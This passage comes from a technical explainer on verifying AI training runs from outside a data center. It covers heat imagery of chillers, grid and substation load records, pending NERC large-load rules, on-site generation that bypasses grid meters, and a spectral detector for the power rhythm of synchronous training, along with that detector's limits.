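Gauld and colleagues checked other explanations more carefully than the surface-temperature study did. They compared April to July of 2025 with the same months of 2026 and found that average nitrogen dioxide within 10 kilometers had risen by 50%. Another power plant 1.5 kilometers away emitted only about 20 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, and the wind had weakened by only 15%, so neither could account for the rise. To measure the emissions, they rotated the images to align the wind direction, averaged them over two weeks,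 and subtracted the city's background pollution. They tested the method on seven power plants with monitors in their stacks, found that its estimates were too low by a factor of 1.78 on average, and corrected for that. Nobody seems to have published a similar calibration for data-center chillers.

Emissions lagged behind the arrival of new turbines, which suggests that some stood idle at first. Estimating power output from the emissions is harder. The study's figure of 0.93 grams per kilowatt-hour for turbines without the cleaning equipment comes from dividing emissions by installed capacity, so it already depends on an assumption about output. The method would also miss a cleaner plant of the same size, because emissions at the permitted level are too small for TEMPO to detect.

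### Sun, wind, cloud and spare chillers

On a sunny afternoon, a dark roof over an empty hall can be hotter than a working chiller. SatVu's cameras use mid-wave infrared, in which reflected sunlight also adds to the signal by day. Night images avoid the reflected sunlight, but concrete and asphalt release stored heat for hours after sunset. An image from SatVu's HotSat-2 satellite shows the roads of Riyadh glowing at night. The best time to take images is therefore usually just before dawn.

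Wind cools the surfaces that the camera measures. If a transformer's casing sheds 300 watts per square meter, and a light breeze carries away 10 watts per square meter for each degree the casing is warmer than the air, the casing will be 30 °C warmer than the air. A stronger wind that carries away 20 watts per square meter per degree cuts the difference to 15 °C, although the transformer gives off just as much heat.

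Clouds block thermal infrared completely, so SatVu's images can't provide the monitoring "regardless of weather" that it advertises. Smoke is less of an obstacle. *Wildfire Propagation Modeling using Satellite-Derived Parameters and Generalized Elliptical Frames* (2025) notes that thermal sensors can find fires through dense smoke and at night.

The cooling system can mislead an analyst even in a perfect image. On a cold night, many sites can turn off their chillers' compressors and cool the servers with outside air, so the chillers look idle while the servers run at full load. Operators also keep spare chillers and rotate which ones run. If a site has 100 chillers and needs 60, it could run all of them at 60% or run 60 at full power and leave 40 off. In the second case, an analyst might conclude that 40% of the site was idle.

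Transformers are a useful second check because they carry the site's electricity whatever the weather. But they give off some heat whenever they are live, even if nothing is drawing power from them. The additional heat from the load grows with the square of the current, so at half load it is only a quarter of its full-load value. Contractors also often test a new building with banks of electric heaters, which can make the whole cooling system appear to be in heavy use before any servers arrive.

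The best comparison is often within the same image. Two identical chillers on one roof get the same sun and wind, so a large temperature difference between them probably comes from how hard each is working. To compare different dates, an analyst needs images from the same hour and season, in similar weather, and a patch of nearby land to measure changes that affected the whole area. Janosov compared greenness this way, using the same time of year each year and subtracting the change in land more than 3 kilometers from the site.

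Researchers in Phoenix controlled for the weather by driving cars with thermometers simultaneously upwind and downwind of four data centers of 36 to 169 megawatts. ASU News reports that the downwind air was 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer on average and at most 2.2 °C warmer. The researchers could detect the effect up to about 500 meters from the site.

### What an occasional image can answer

An occasional image is most useful for telling when a site is running, the first of the three things an outsider might want to know. A sharp night image showing a whole row of hot chillers is good evidence that the cooling was working when the satellite passed. Cold chillers are weaker evidence that a site is off, because they may be spares or the night may be cool. A good case that a site is idle needs several cold images, preferably showing cold transformers too.

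Heat images can date a site's startup only to within the gap between two usable images. If a satellite passes every 16 days, the site started up sometime in the 16 days between the last cold image and the first hot one, or in a 32-day window if cloud blocked a pass between them. A 90-day training run would get five or six passes, and the site could shut down for a week between two of them without the shutdown appearing in any image.

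Heat images give only a rough idea of how much computing is going on. If four of eight identical buildings stay cold in image after image, the site is probably drawing no more than about half its capacity. How much power the other four are drawing is much less certain, because nobody has published a comparison of heat images with metered load.

A heat image is almost no help with the third question, what kind of work a site is doing. The chillers at Rockdale were removing heat from bitcoin machines, but they would have been just as warm removing the same amount of heat from AI chips. The rapid power swings that distinguish training from inference fade before the heat reaches the roof. An observer needs a continuous record of the site's electrical load to follow those swings.

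## Following a site's load through grid and substation data

When a data center buys electricity from the grid, the utility continuously records its load in order to bill for the power and keep its lines from overloading. How much this record reveals about a training run depends on how often the load is measured and whether the measurement covers one site or a whole region. The public usually sees only the regional totals.

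### From hourly totals to fault recorders

Grid operators publish the total load of their regions, usually hourly. A utility's billing meter records a single customer's load, typically every 15 minutes for a large customer. The utility also monitors its substations through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), a control system that collects readings every few seconds. Phasor measurement units, or PMUs, typically report voltage and current 30 or 60 times a second. They stamp each reading with satellite time, so engineers can line up measurements from distant places.

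Fault recorders are even faster, but they store their most detailed data only when voltage or current crosses a set limit. A recorder might therefore store nothing during a month of ordinary training, though it would capture a short circuit on a nearby line in great detail. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability rules for the US grid. Its *PRC-002-3* requires at least 16 samples per cycle of the alternating current, or 960 a second on a 60-hertz grid. *PRC-028-1*, which NERC's draft rules for data centers draw on, requires 64 samples per cycle and, for some equipment, records at least two seconds long.

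| Record | Typical interval | Who holds it | What it can show of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional load | 1 hour | the public | almost nothing, unless the site is a large part of the region |
| Billing meter | 15 minutes | utility and customer | start, end and long pauses |
| SCADA | a few seconds | utility and grid operator | also failures and restarts, and possibly very slow steps |
| PMU | 1/30 to 1/60 second | utility and grid operator | also the rhythm of single steps |
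| Fault recorder | about 1/1,000 second or less, in short bursts | utility or site owner | how the site reacts to a fault on the grid |
| Home power-quality sensor | a fraction of a second | the sensor company | distorted voltage in the neighborhood |

A site might draw 300 megawatts while training and 75 while idle, about the same ratio Latif and colleagues measured on a single server. If a broken chip stops the whole run for three minutes, a SCADA system that reads every five seconds records 36 low readings in a row. A 15-minute meter records one average of 255 megawatts instead of 300, which a slight slowdown lasting the full 15 minutes could also produce. The stall lowers an hourly average by only about 11 megawatts.

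Detecting single training steps requires much faster readings. A PMU can follow steps that repeat once a second, but SCADA is too slow. The 20-second steps that Meta reported would each span about four SCADA readings, so they might be barely visible.

Even a slow meter can provide evidence of training at some sites. *The Unseen AI Disruptions for Power Grids* (Li, Mughees and colleagues, 2024) puts the ratio of peak to average power close to 1 for a data center on a long training job, compared with 1.5 to 2 for a conventional one. Weeks of flat, high readings on a billing meter would therefore be consistent with training, but a bitcoin mine can produce them too.

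### A 300-megawatt site in a 20-gigawatt region

Suppose the same site starts a run in a region with a load of 20,000 megawatts. Regional load can change by thousands of megawatts between night and afternoon, so an analyst would look for the run in the difference between the actual load and the forecast. If the hourly forecast is typically off by 3%, that difference is about 600 megawatts. The run adds 225 megawatts, little more than a third of that. If it starts at half past the hour, the average for that hour rises by only about 112 megawatts.

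Forecast errors persist from hour to hour, because a heat wave that forecasters underestimate can last for days, so averaging over many hours helps less than it would if the errors were independent. With independent hourly errors, comparing the 57 hours before the start with the 57 hours after it would cut the uncertainty in the difference to 600 × √(2/57), or about 112 megawatts, half the size of the change. If each day provides only one independent error, the same precision takes almost two months of data on either side. In that time other data centers grow, factories open or close, and the forecasters adjust their model to the new load. Even a clear rise of 225 megawatts would not show which site caused it.

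On the site's own feeder, the line that supplies it, the measured load rises from 75 to 300 megawatts. This fourfold increase is visible without statistical analysis, and the utility's SCADA system would show it within seconds.

Grid rules may make the rise gradual. Li and colleagues warn that training can go from a cold start to peak load almost instantly, a jump of tens of megawatts, and some grid companies restrict such jumps. CAISO's *Large Load Technical Requirements Straw Proposal* (2026), from California's grid operator and several utilities, would limit a large load's ramp rate to an average of 20 megawatts a minute over any ten minutes. At a steady 20 megawatts a minute, the example site would take about 11 minutes to reach full power, and the rise would still be easy to see on its feeder.

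Groups of substations fall between the region and the feeder in scale. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) includes the maximum loads that Dominion, the main utility in northern Virginia, has published for four clusters of data centers. The largest cluster, in Loudoun County, peaks at 4,248 megawatts, so a rise of 225 megawatts would be about 5% of its peak. The same rise would be 43% of the Mecklenburg cluster's peak of 519 megawatts. Continuous readings for a small cluster could therefore reveal a large training run, but the published figures are only maximums.

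Even grid operators don't always have good readings. In *Emerging Large Loads in CAISO*, Motley (2026), who directs short-term forecasting at California's grid operator, lists gaps in telemetry among the problems that large loads cause for the operator. She also says these loads make demand harder to forecast. That would also make a single training run harder to find in regional data.

### What grid operators have seen

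The best-documented cases are sudden losses of load. At about 7 pm on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt line, and automatic attempts to switch the line back on produced six faults in 82 seconds. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reports that about 1,500 megawatts of load, all of it data centers, dropped off the grid. NERC gives the location only as the Eastern Interconnection, which covers most of eastern North America. PJM, the grid operator for a region that includes Virginia, places both this event and a loss of similar size on February 17, 2025, in Dominion's zone.

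The data centers' own controls, not utility equipment, moved them to backup power because the voltage had dipped. Many of these controls count dips and typically switch a site over after three in one minute, then leave it on backup power until somebody reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of load dropped off the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours.

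A fall in grid load is an unreliable sign that a training run has stopped, because the data center may have switched to backup power and kept computing while the utility's meters showed almost no load. An analyst could check whether the voltage dipped first and whether neighboring data centers disconnected from the grid at the same time, since a crash in one training run would usually cause neither.

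A much larger loss followed on July 22, 2026, when a conductor came loose on another 230-kilovolt line in Dominion's zone. The zone's load fell 22% between consecutive one-minute readings, from 17,448 to 13,579 megawatts. PJM calls it the largest such event it has experienced. Dominion's preliminary timeline, which is accurate to the second, shows two losses, of 2,970 and 1,099 megawatts, 67 seconds apart. Their total is 200 megawatts more than the drop between the one-minute readings.

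Hourly data would have obscured even this event. The load left the grid at 7:56, so the loss lowered the zone's average for the hour ending at 8:00 by about 260 megawatts, or 1.5%. The next hour's average would have shown a larger dip, but it would still have greatly understated the loss because customers had returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

These events show that grid instruments can record data centers' behavior in detail, but a grid fault triggered each one, and nobody had to know what the computers were doing. Other computing loads react similarly. NERC (2026) separately reviewed crypto mines that cut their load when the voltage dipped.

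Swings that start inside the data center would be more useful for following a training run, but there is less public evidence about them. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports "significant oscillations that occur in seconds". This confirms that rapid swings from large computing loads reach the grid, but it doesn't link them to any particular training run.

In *Data Center Developments for Flexible Generation Dispatch*, Fischer, Alden and colleagues simulated the combined load of many jobs by adding up real and synthetic power traces from racks training AI models, with one reading a second. The total swung by 12 to 50%, depending on how the jobs overlapped. They also cite a 2024 survey of utilities in which 26% reported problems with how quickly data centers already on their grids changed their load. The survey is the better evidence that utilities notice these changes,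 but it doesn't separate training from other causes.

Power readings from homes are weaker evidence. In December 2024, Bloomberg News compared readings from home sensors made by Whisker Labs with the locations of data centers. More than three quarters of the readings that showed the most distorted power came from within 50 miles of significant data-center activity. A circle with that radius covers about 7,900 square miles and can contain dozens of data centers along with factories, solar farms and a large city. The pattern gives utilities a reason to investigate, but it can't show when one site starts a training run.

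CAISO and its partner utilities think AI data centers may distort the voltage, but had not proposed limits as of June 2026. Their proposal notes that Dominion and several other grid companies require continuous power-quality monitoring where a large load connects to the grid. Those instruments would reveal far more about one site than sensors in nearby homes.

### Who has to report, and who can look

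Until recently, US grid rules had no separate category for large data centers. NERC sent grid companies a first alert about large loads in 2025, and in April 2026 it proposed that the owners and operators of large computing sites register with it. On May 4, it issued a second alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). In it, NERC asks grid planners to find out how quickly each site's load can rise and fall and what the site will be used for, with AI training and inference as separate categories. NERC also asks transmission owners to install recorders that run continuously at low resolution and switch to high resolution when something happens. Grid companies had to respond to the alert but don't have to follow its recommendations.

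Binding rules are on the way. In July, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, in FERC (2026), directed NERC to file standards by the end of the year. Meier (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Update*, describes three drafts from August:

- CLO-001 requires data for grid models, including the expected uses or behavior of the computers, with an update at least every 13 months.
- CLO-002 requires data centers to supply whatever operating data grid operators specify for real-time monitoring.
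- CLO-003 requires recorders at the main transformer, with synchronized clocks, and the release of their data on request.

The standards would apply to sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more. NERC estimates that this threshold would capture 86% of the data-center load expected in the US by the end of 2027, while a 75-megawatt threshold would capture 80% (Brinckman 2026, *NERC Computational Load Standards*). Texas already uses 75 megawatts for its own large-load rules. A site that trains a model at tens of megawatts could fall below either threshold.

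The standards were not yet in force in early December 2026. In mid-October, they still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Brinckman had estimated that FERC would approve NERC's standards in the first quarter of 2027.

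Regional rules are often more specific about instruments. The Californian proposal would require PMUs, fault recorders and SCADA at every main transformer that serves a large load. Sites would stream PMU and SCADA readings to the transmission owner in real time and keep fault recordings for at least 30 days. Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, already requires PMUs and fault recorders. Southern Company, a utility group in the southeastern US, requires equipment that can detect oscillations across a wide area.

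Some of these companies also limit load swings at the frequencies at which training steps often repeat. The Long Island Power Authority allows no more than 10 megawatts of variation between 0.1 and 5 cycles a second, a range that includes steps lasting from 0.2 to 10 seconds. It has to measure these swings to enforce the limit, which improves the data for detecting training. But the limit also weakens the signal, because a 300-megawatt site that complied, perhaps by using batteries, would vary by only about 3% of its load in this range.

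The detailed data goes to the utility, the grid operator and the engineers who plan and coordinate the network, and almost none of it is public. NERC's rules protect confidential information, and its reports to FERC on responses to the alert are anonymized. An outside analyst would need help from one of these organizations, a legal right to the records, or stolen access. An inspector with the operator's consent may find much of the equipment already in place, but would have to trust whoever runs it.

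Energy statistics are far too coarse to follow a training run. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2026) announced pilot surveys of 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the Northern Virginia–Washington, DC, area. The surveys are voluntary and ask about at least one data center per company. In a letter to the US Senate, EIA lists annual electricity use among the questions. According to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026), EIA plans a mandatory survey after the pilots, which were due to end by September 30, 2026.

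If the 300-megawatt site trained for 90 days and sat idle for the rest of the year, it would use about 1,143 gigawatt-hours. A site that drew a steady 130 megawatts would have almost the same annual total.

A 2024 European Union regulation also requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report their energy use annually to a European database, and it provides for publishing only aggregated results. The threshold is a hundred times lower than NERC's, so the database should cover many more sites, but annual figures can't show when any of them starts a training run.

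### Electricity that never crosses the grid meter

All these grid records have the same gap. A meter at the grid connection measures only what the site imports:

Grid import = facility power − on-site generation + exports

Suppose the 300-megawatt site has its own gas turbines and exports nothing. While idle, it draws its 75 megawatts from the grid. When the training run starts, the turbines supply the other 225, and the grid meter still reads 75. Even a PMU on the feeder might show little more than a brief disturbance while the turbines ramp up to meet the load. A battery counts as generation while it discharges and as extra load while it charges.

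As an extreme case, Colossus 2 ran entirely on nearby gas turbines as of May 2026, so a utility's records would have contained no information about its training runs.

The new rules close only part of this gap. NERC's May alert asks planners to collect information about on-site generation, including a full model of any generator that will run in parallel with the grid. Draft CLO-003 would require records of when the circuit breakers on such generators open and close, which would show that a turbine had connected but not how much power it was producing. Grid operators could ask for the output under CLO-002. However, NERC's definition of a computational load site covers only sites whose supply equipment connects to the main grid, so a data center that runs entirely on its own power appears to fall outside the standards.

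FERC's orders to regional grid operators also cover generation behind the customer's meter, according to a law firm's summary (Buchalter, 2026). *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that the operators filed their proposals in November. EIA's pilot surveys cover on-site generation too, but a yearly total would not show when the turbines were running.

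To follow a training run at a site with its own generators, an observer needs simultaneous readings of the grid import and every generator's output. A meter on the cables that feed the computer halls would make these separate readings unnecessary, because it measures electricity from every source, but installing one requires access to the site.

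## Telling training from other work in a fast power trace

A meter that records power several times a second can help show what kind of work the computers are doing, which heat images and slow load records leave unclear. Most large training runs repeat a short cycle of high and low power, unlike a steady stress test, so the meter would probably distinguish training from the stress test that drew almost the same power in Latif and colleagues' measurements.

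### Why synchronous training has a rhythm

In each step of synchronous training, every GPU first processes its own share of the data. It computes the model's predictions in the forward pass, then works out in the backward pass how each of the model's internal numbers should change to reduce the errors. The results, called gradients, differ between GPUs because their data differs. The GPUs then average their gradients in an exchange called an all-reduce, so that every copy of the model changes in the same way.

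*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025) includes power readings from a large production training job on Nvidia H100 GPUs. The GPUs drew close to their maximum rated power while computing and could fall almost to idle power while exchanging data. Such drops occur from about once a second to once every few tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job.

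The rhythm shows up in a whole building's load because the GPUs pause together. If 10,000 GPUs drop by 200 watts at the same moment, the total drops by 2 megawatts. If each GPU fluctuated by 200 watts at its own random times, most of the changes would cancel out, and the total would typically fluctuate by only 200 × √10,000 watts, or 20 kilowatts.

Measurements from a real cluster provide some evidence for this. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, fine-tuned a language model on 2 to 16 servers, each with four H100s, and recorded power ten times a second. The fluctuations grew in proportion to the number of servers, so they were about eight times as large with 16 servers as with two. If the servers had fluctuated independently, the increase would have been only 2.8 times. Some of the variation came from start-up and from pauses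 to evaluate the model, which also affect all the servers at once.

### A two-phase model of the load

Min-Seung Ko and Hao Zhu, two electrical engineers at the University of Texas at Austin, reduced this behavior to a simple model in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. They wanted to know whether AI data centers could set off oscillations in the grid. Each training step has a compute phase and a communication phase:

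Length of a step = 1 ÷ [f₀ × (1 + ξ)]

Power while computing = P × (1 + Δ₁ + η₁)

Power while communicating = P × (1 − Δ₂ + η₂)

Here f₀ is the iteration cadence, drawn at random between 0.5 and 1.5 hertz for each run, and ξ randomly varies the length of each step by about 10%. P is the normal power during the compute phase, which fills 55 to 80% of the step. Δ₁ and Δ₂ average 0 and 0.3, and each varies by about 5 percentage points from step to step, so power falls by about 30% on average during communication. The η terms add fast noise of a few percent within each phase.

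If a training run takes one step per second (1 hertz) and draws 100 megawatts while computing, a typical step would draw about 100 megawatts for 0.7 seconds and 70 megawatts for 0.3 seconds. Fine-tuning follows the same pattern, but at 0.3 to 0.7 hertz and with a power drop of about 80%.

Ko and Zhu had no measurements from a large AI data center, because none were public. They took the cadence from reports of grid disturbances near 1 hertz and the length and depth of the phases from published studies of GPUs.

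### Why inference lacks a steady rhythm

A model answering requests also works in repeated steps, because it writes one token, or piece of text, at a time. But the serving software adds new requests and removes finished ones at every step, so the amount of work keeps changing. Different copies of the model also run at their own pace. The load of a whole site therefore depends on how much the rises and falls in its machines' power use coincide, according to *From Servers to Sites* (2026). In *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a public dataset of GPU power readings, steady serving produced repeated swings as the model alternated between reading prompts and writing answers, while fine-tuning also produced a large drop each time the system saved a checkpoint.

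Ko and Zhu didn't model inference, so Kimpson and colleagues built their own inference model for their work on detecting training. It starts with a constant load at half of peak power. To represent answers being generated, it adds random noise between 0.1 and 4 hertz, which slowly grows and shrinks as the mix of requests changes. Short bursts at random times represent prompts. They deliberately made the noise strong. Their simulated inference has more total power than training at the frequencies where they look for a rhythm, but none of its peaks stands out nearly as much as training's do.

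### Following a cadence that drifts

Any repeating pattern can be broken down into sine waves, one at the rate of repetition and others at multiples of it. A spectrum shows how strong each frequency is. Training steps that repeat at a steady 1 hertz therefore produce a narrow peak at 1 hertz, called a line. Power draw from inference fluctuates over a wide range of frequencies and produces no lasting line.

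Kimpson and colleagues simulated a data center in which one large job had 90% of the computing load's peak power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. Each trace lasted five minutes, with 20 readings a second. The large job was training in half of the traces and inference in the other half. The detector had to find the main run's line among the weak lines from the background jobs.

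In real clusters, a single slow GPU holds up all the others, so the cadence changes when a chip overheats or a network link gets congested. To simulate this, Kimpson and colleagues multiplied the cadence by a factor g that wanders around 1:

g − 1 = 0.98 × (previous g − 1) + a small random change

Each step keeps 98% of the previous step's deviation, so a slowdown persists for about 50 steps. In Ko and Zhu's model, by contrast, the random 10% variation starts afresh at every step and leaves the average cadence unchanged.

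To follow a drifting line, the detector first makes a spectrogram, a series of spectra that shows how the strength of each frequency changes over time. It cuts the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculates a spectrum for each. The frames are long enough to separate frequencies 0.0625 hertz apart, which gives 23 frequency bins between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz. In each frame, the detector then measures how far every bin stands out:

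L = ln(power in the bin) − ln(median power of all 23 bins)

L is 0 for a bin with the median power and 2 for a bin with 7.4 times the median. Because L compares bins within a single frame, a general rise in the site's load doesn't look like a line.

Finally, the detector looks for the best path through the spectrogram, choosing one bin per frame. The score of a path is

V = (1/N) × [ΣL − λ × Σ|k − previous k|]

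where N is the number of frames and k is the number of the bin that the path uses in each frame. The first sum adds up how much the chosen bins stand out. The second adds up how many bins the path moves between frames, and λ, which Kimpson and colleagues set to 1, is the penalty for each move. Suppose a line has an L of 2 in all 36 frames and drifts by nine bins in total. Its score is (72 − 9) ÷ 36, or 1.75. A path that jumps around to collect random peaks loses most of what it gains.

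There are 23³⁶ possible paths, far too many to try one by one. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one efficiently. For each bin in a frame, it keeps only the best path that ends there, then extends those 23 paths to the next frame.

The detector reports training if V exceeds a threshold, which Kimpson and colleagues set so that about 1% of the inference traces would trigger a false alarm. The threshold was about 0.91 in their main example, where an inference trace scored 0.73. The inference score is well above zero because the search always finds some path through the random peaks.

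With that threshold, the detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs however much the cadence drifted, and all of them when the typical drift was 0.4 hertz or less. A simpler filter that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency found 98% of runs with no drift, 59% with a drift of 0.1 hertz and 23% with 0.4 hertz.

The gap between the two methods may be smaller for ordinary runs. A drift of 0.4 hertz is very large for a cadence near 1 hertz, and the simulated cadence drifts over about a minute. Kimpson and colleagues cite some slowdowns that last for a whole job. A run that is slow throughout still has a nearly steady cadence within any five minutes, so the simple filter could find it.

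The 1% false-alarm rate is also imprecise because it comes from only 200 inference traces, of which at most two could pass the threshold. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 3.6%.

### From five minutes to a day

A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so even if the false-alarm rate per window really were 1%, a site that never trains would produce about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows. For each one, they calculate p, roughly the share of 5,000 simulated inference windows that scored at least as high. They convert p to a measure of evidence, e = 1 ÷ (2√p), and keep a running product of the e values through the day. The test raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000.

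An average inference window has a p of 0.5 and an e of 0.71, so the product tends to shrink at a site that runs only inference. A window that outscores all 5,000 has an e of about 35, and two of those in a row are enough to raise an alarm. The test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of inference. With the strongest disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tried, 13% of training runs went undetected for a full day. In small-scale training, that disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same result.

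### The minimum meter

A meter with a long averaging window can erase the rhythm before the detector gets to work. Suppose the load contains a sine wave of frequency f, and each reading is the average over a window of τ seconds. If the window covers exactly one full cycle, the high half cancels the low half and the average doesn't change at all. For any window, integrating the sine wave over τ seconds and dividing by τ gives the share of its height that remains:

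Share remaining = |sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|

For a cadence of 1 hertz and a half-second window, fτ is 0.5. The sine of π/2 is 1, and 1 ÷ (π/2) is 0.64, so the meter keeps 64% of the signal. With a one-second window, the sine of π is 0 and nothing remains. The same formula gives the figures for other cadences:

| Cadence | 0.25-second window | 0.5-second window | 1-second window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 Hz | 97% | 90% | 64% |
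| 1 Hz | 90% | 64% | 0% |
| 1.5 Hz | 78% | 30% | 21% |

In the simulations, the detector still found 94% of runs with a half-second window but only 32% with a one-second window, although the meter reported 20 times a second in both cases.

The meter also has to report often enough. Readings taken at regular intervals can represent frequencies only up to half the sampling rate, so two readings a second cover cadences up to 1 hertz. A faster cadence shows up at a false, lower frequency; at two readings a second, 1.3 hertz looks like 0.7 hertz. The detector doesn't need the true cadence, so it works almost as well with the false one. At one reading a second, however, it found only 33% of runs.

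This is how Kimpson and colleagues arrived at their minimum of two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less. That minimum assumes the meter has no anti-alias filter, a common component that removes frequencies too high for the sampling rate. A meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole band.

Two readings a second are barely enough to show the cycle in the earlier example, where the load alternated between 35 and 7 megawatts. The half-second readings showed the cycle because the windows lined up with it. If the windows started at a different moment, each could include half of the dip, and every reading would be 26.6 megawatts. Small variations in a real run would soon shift the timing, but a faster meter, such as a phasor measurement unit, avoids the problem.

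The equipment between the chips and the meter must also let the rhythm through, which power smoothing can prevent.

### How well the model matches real clusters

All of these detection rates come from simulated traces. Kimpson and colleagues plan to repeat the test with an external meter on real multi-GPU training, but they don't yet have the hardware. Their measurements on one A100, an older Nvidia GPU, can't confirm or refute these rates, because a single GPU doesn't have to wait for others. Its power changed by only a few watts out of about 370 with each step.

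Measurements from larger systems suggest that the model's 30% drop may be an underestimate. Jensen and colleagues cite reductions of 80 to 95% in a fraction of a second. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) shows a real trace that switches between about 50 and 100% of the rated load once a second. Deeper drops would make the line stronger and easier to find.

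The cadence is a bigger concern. A search from 0.3 to 1.7 hertz covers steps that last between 0.6 and 3.3 seconds, and several sources describe slower ones:

- *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) uses 1 to 10 seconds as its range.
- Krajacic and colleagues give a range of 0.05 to 1 hertz for swings of tens of megawatts, or one cycle every 1 to 20 seconds.
- Meta reported steps of about 20 seconds in its work on training with 100,000 GPUs.

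The published trace from Choukse and colleagues partly supports both views. They found that its fluctuations were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 hertz, which overlaps well with the search band. But Jensen and colleagues analyzed a version of the same trace and found that the largest dips came about every 22 seconds, or at 0.045 hertz. A 16-second frame would contain one of those dips or none. The dips would also produce weaker lines at every multiple of 0.045 hertz, too close together for the detector to separate. It is unclear whether the detector would find the job from the faster fluctuations alone.

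A verifier could search for slower rhythms, but would have to record for longer. At 0.5 hertz, a 16-second frame contains eight cycles. Eight 22-second cycles take almost three minutes, so 36 overlapping frames would span about 54 minutes instead of five. The meter could be slower, since a five-second average keeps 90% of the amplitude of a 20-second rhythm.

Short dips are harder to detect at any cadence. For a load that switches between two levels, the height of the sine wave at the step rate is

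Height = (2/π) × swing × |sin(πD)|

where D is the share of the time spent at the higher level. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion* calculates that 100,000 H100s would swing by 66.7 megawatts, which with a D of 0.8 gives a sine wave of 24.9 megawatts. If the same swing lasted only one second in every 22, the height would be about 6 megawatts.

The false-alarm rate depends on the inference model, which nobody has compared with measurements from a real site. A verifier would have to recalibrate the threshold for each data center before relying on the detector, ideally using a period known to contain no training. Classifiers that use readings from single chips, such as those in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), have been tested on real hardware, but they need much closer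 access.

### Loads that look like training

The detector looks for a persistent rhythm, and training isn't the only possible cause. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five other loads:

- a program that goes through all the steps of training and then throws away the result
- a program that computes gradients but never updates a model
- a repeating calculation unrelated to AI
- a power controller that cycles 0.4 times a second
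- inference requests that arrive in regular waves

Three classifiers that used more information than the path score alone each labeled at least 97% of the traces from every load as training. These percentages are weak evidence of how often mistakes would happen in practice, because the simulation built in most of the resemblance. For example, the program that discards its results used exactly the same simulated power as real training. Still, if two loads draw power in the same pattern, no detector can tell them apart from power readings alone, however fast the meter is.

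Batch inference is probably the most important kind of work that could be mistaken for training. A company that tests a model on a large set of questions can process them in equal groups, one after another, without the irregular timing of live users' requests. The GPUs may then work and pause together much as they do in training. Vercellino and colleagues expect batch inference to draw close to the chips' maximum power, so its average load could also resemble that of training.

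Power controllers may interfere less with detecting training at large sites. Kimpson and colleagues measured a rhythm of 0.31 to 0.45 hertz from the power-management system of their A100, at the lower end of the search band. But controllers on separate cards should cycle independently. If so, the combined controller rhythm of 10,000 cards would be about 100 times stronger than that of one card, while the rhythm of synchronous training would be 10,000 times stronger.

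Gravitational-wave observatories have a similar problem with vibrations from their own equipment, so they keep lists of the known noise frequencies to ignore. A verifier could make a list like this for each data center, but would need access to the hardware.

Permitted training also causes unwanted alarms. If an agreement allows fine-tuning or small training runs, the detector will find those too. It can't identify which run a line belongs to or how much computation the run uses.

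### Reinforcement learning

The inference-like stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes the answers it will learn from, can take up most of the time. In the Olmo 3 project, Morrison and colleagues found that this stage took about eight times as long as the training step that followed.

In *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026) measured GPU power at Nvidia under three ways of arranging this work. They wanted to save energy rather than detect training, but the three arrangements should look quite different on a site's meter.

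In the simplest arrangement, the same GPUs alternate between writing answers and training on them. Each cycle in these tests ended with a single training batch, which held all 512 answers when there were 64 problems with eight answers each. The main rhythm would be the cycle, because there was no long series of training steps to produce a rhythm near 1 hertz. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, an answer of 4,096 tokens, the limit in some of the tests, takes 82 seconds to write. Answers from Olmo 3's reasoning model averaged over 10,000 tokens, which would take more than three minutes at the same speed. Such a cycle is far too slow for the detector's search band, but substation readings taken every few seconds might show it.

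Another arrangement uses separate groups of GPUs that wait for each other, and the power trace then depends on the size of each group. Suppose a busy GPU draws 600 watts and a waiting one draws 100. With eight GPUs for writing and 32 for training, one of the splits that Sharma and colleagues tested, the total would alternate between 8 and 20 kilowatts. With 20 GPUs in each group, the total would stay at 14 kilowatts, and the meter would show no cycle even though the work alternated.

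In the third arrangement, writing and training happen at the same time. The writing GPUs keep producing answers while the others train the model on earlier ones, which evens out the load further, though some rhythm may remain. In one version, all the writing GPUs pause briefly to load the updated model. In another, they finish their current answers first, so power should dip as the last few long answers finish. Sharma and colleagues didn't report what either version would look like in the power trace of a whole building.

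They also showed that power levels can change for ordinary business reasons. Their software lowered the GPUs' clock speeds separately for writing and training, which saved up to 16.9% of the GPU energy per token used in training and slowed a full run by less than 2%. A verifier who had learned the usual power level of each stage would have to relearn them after such an update.

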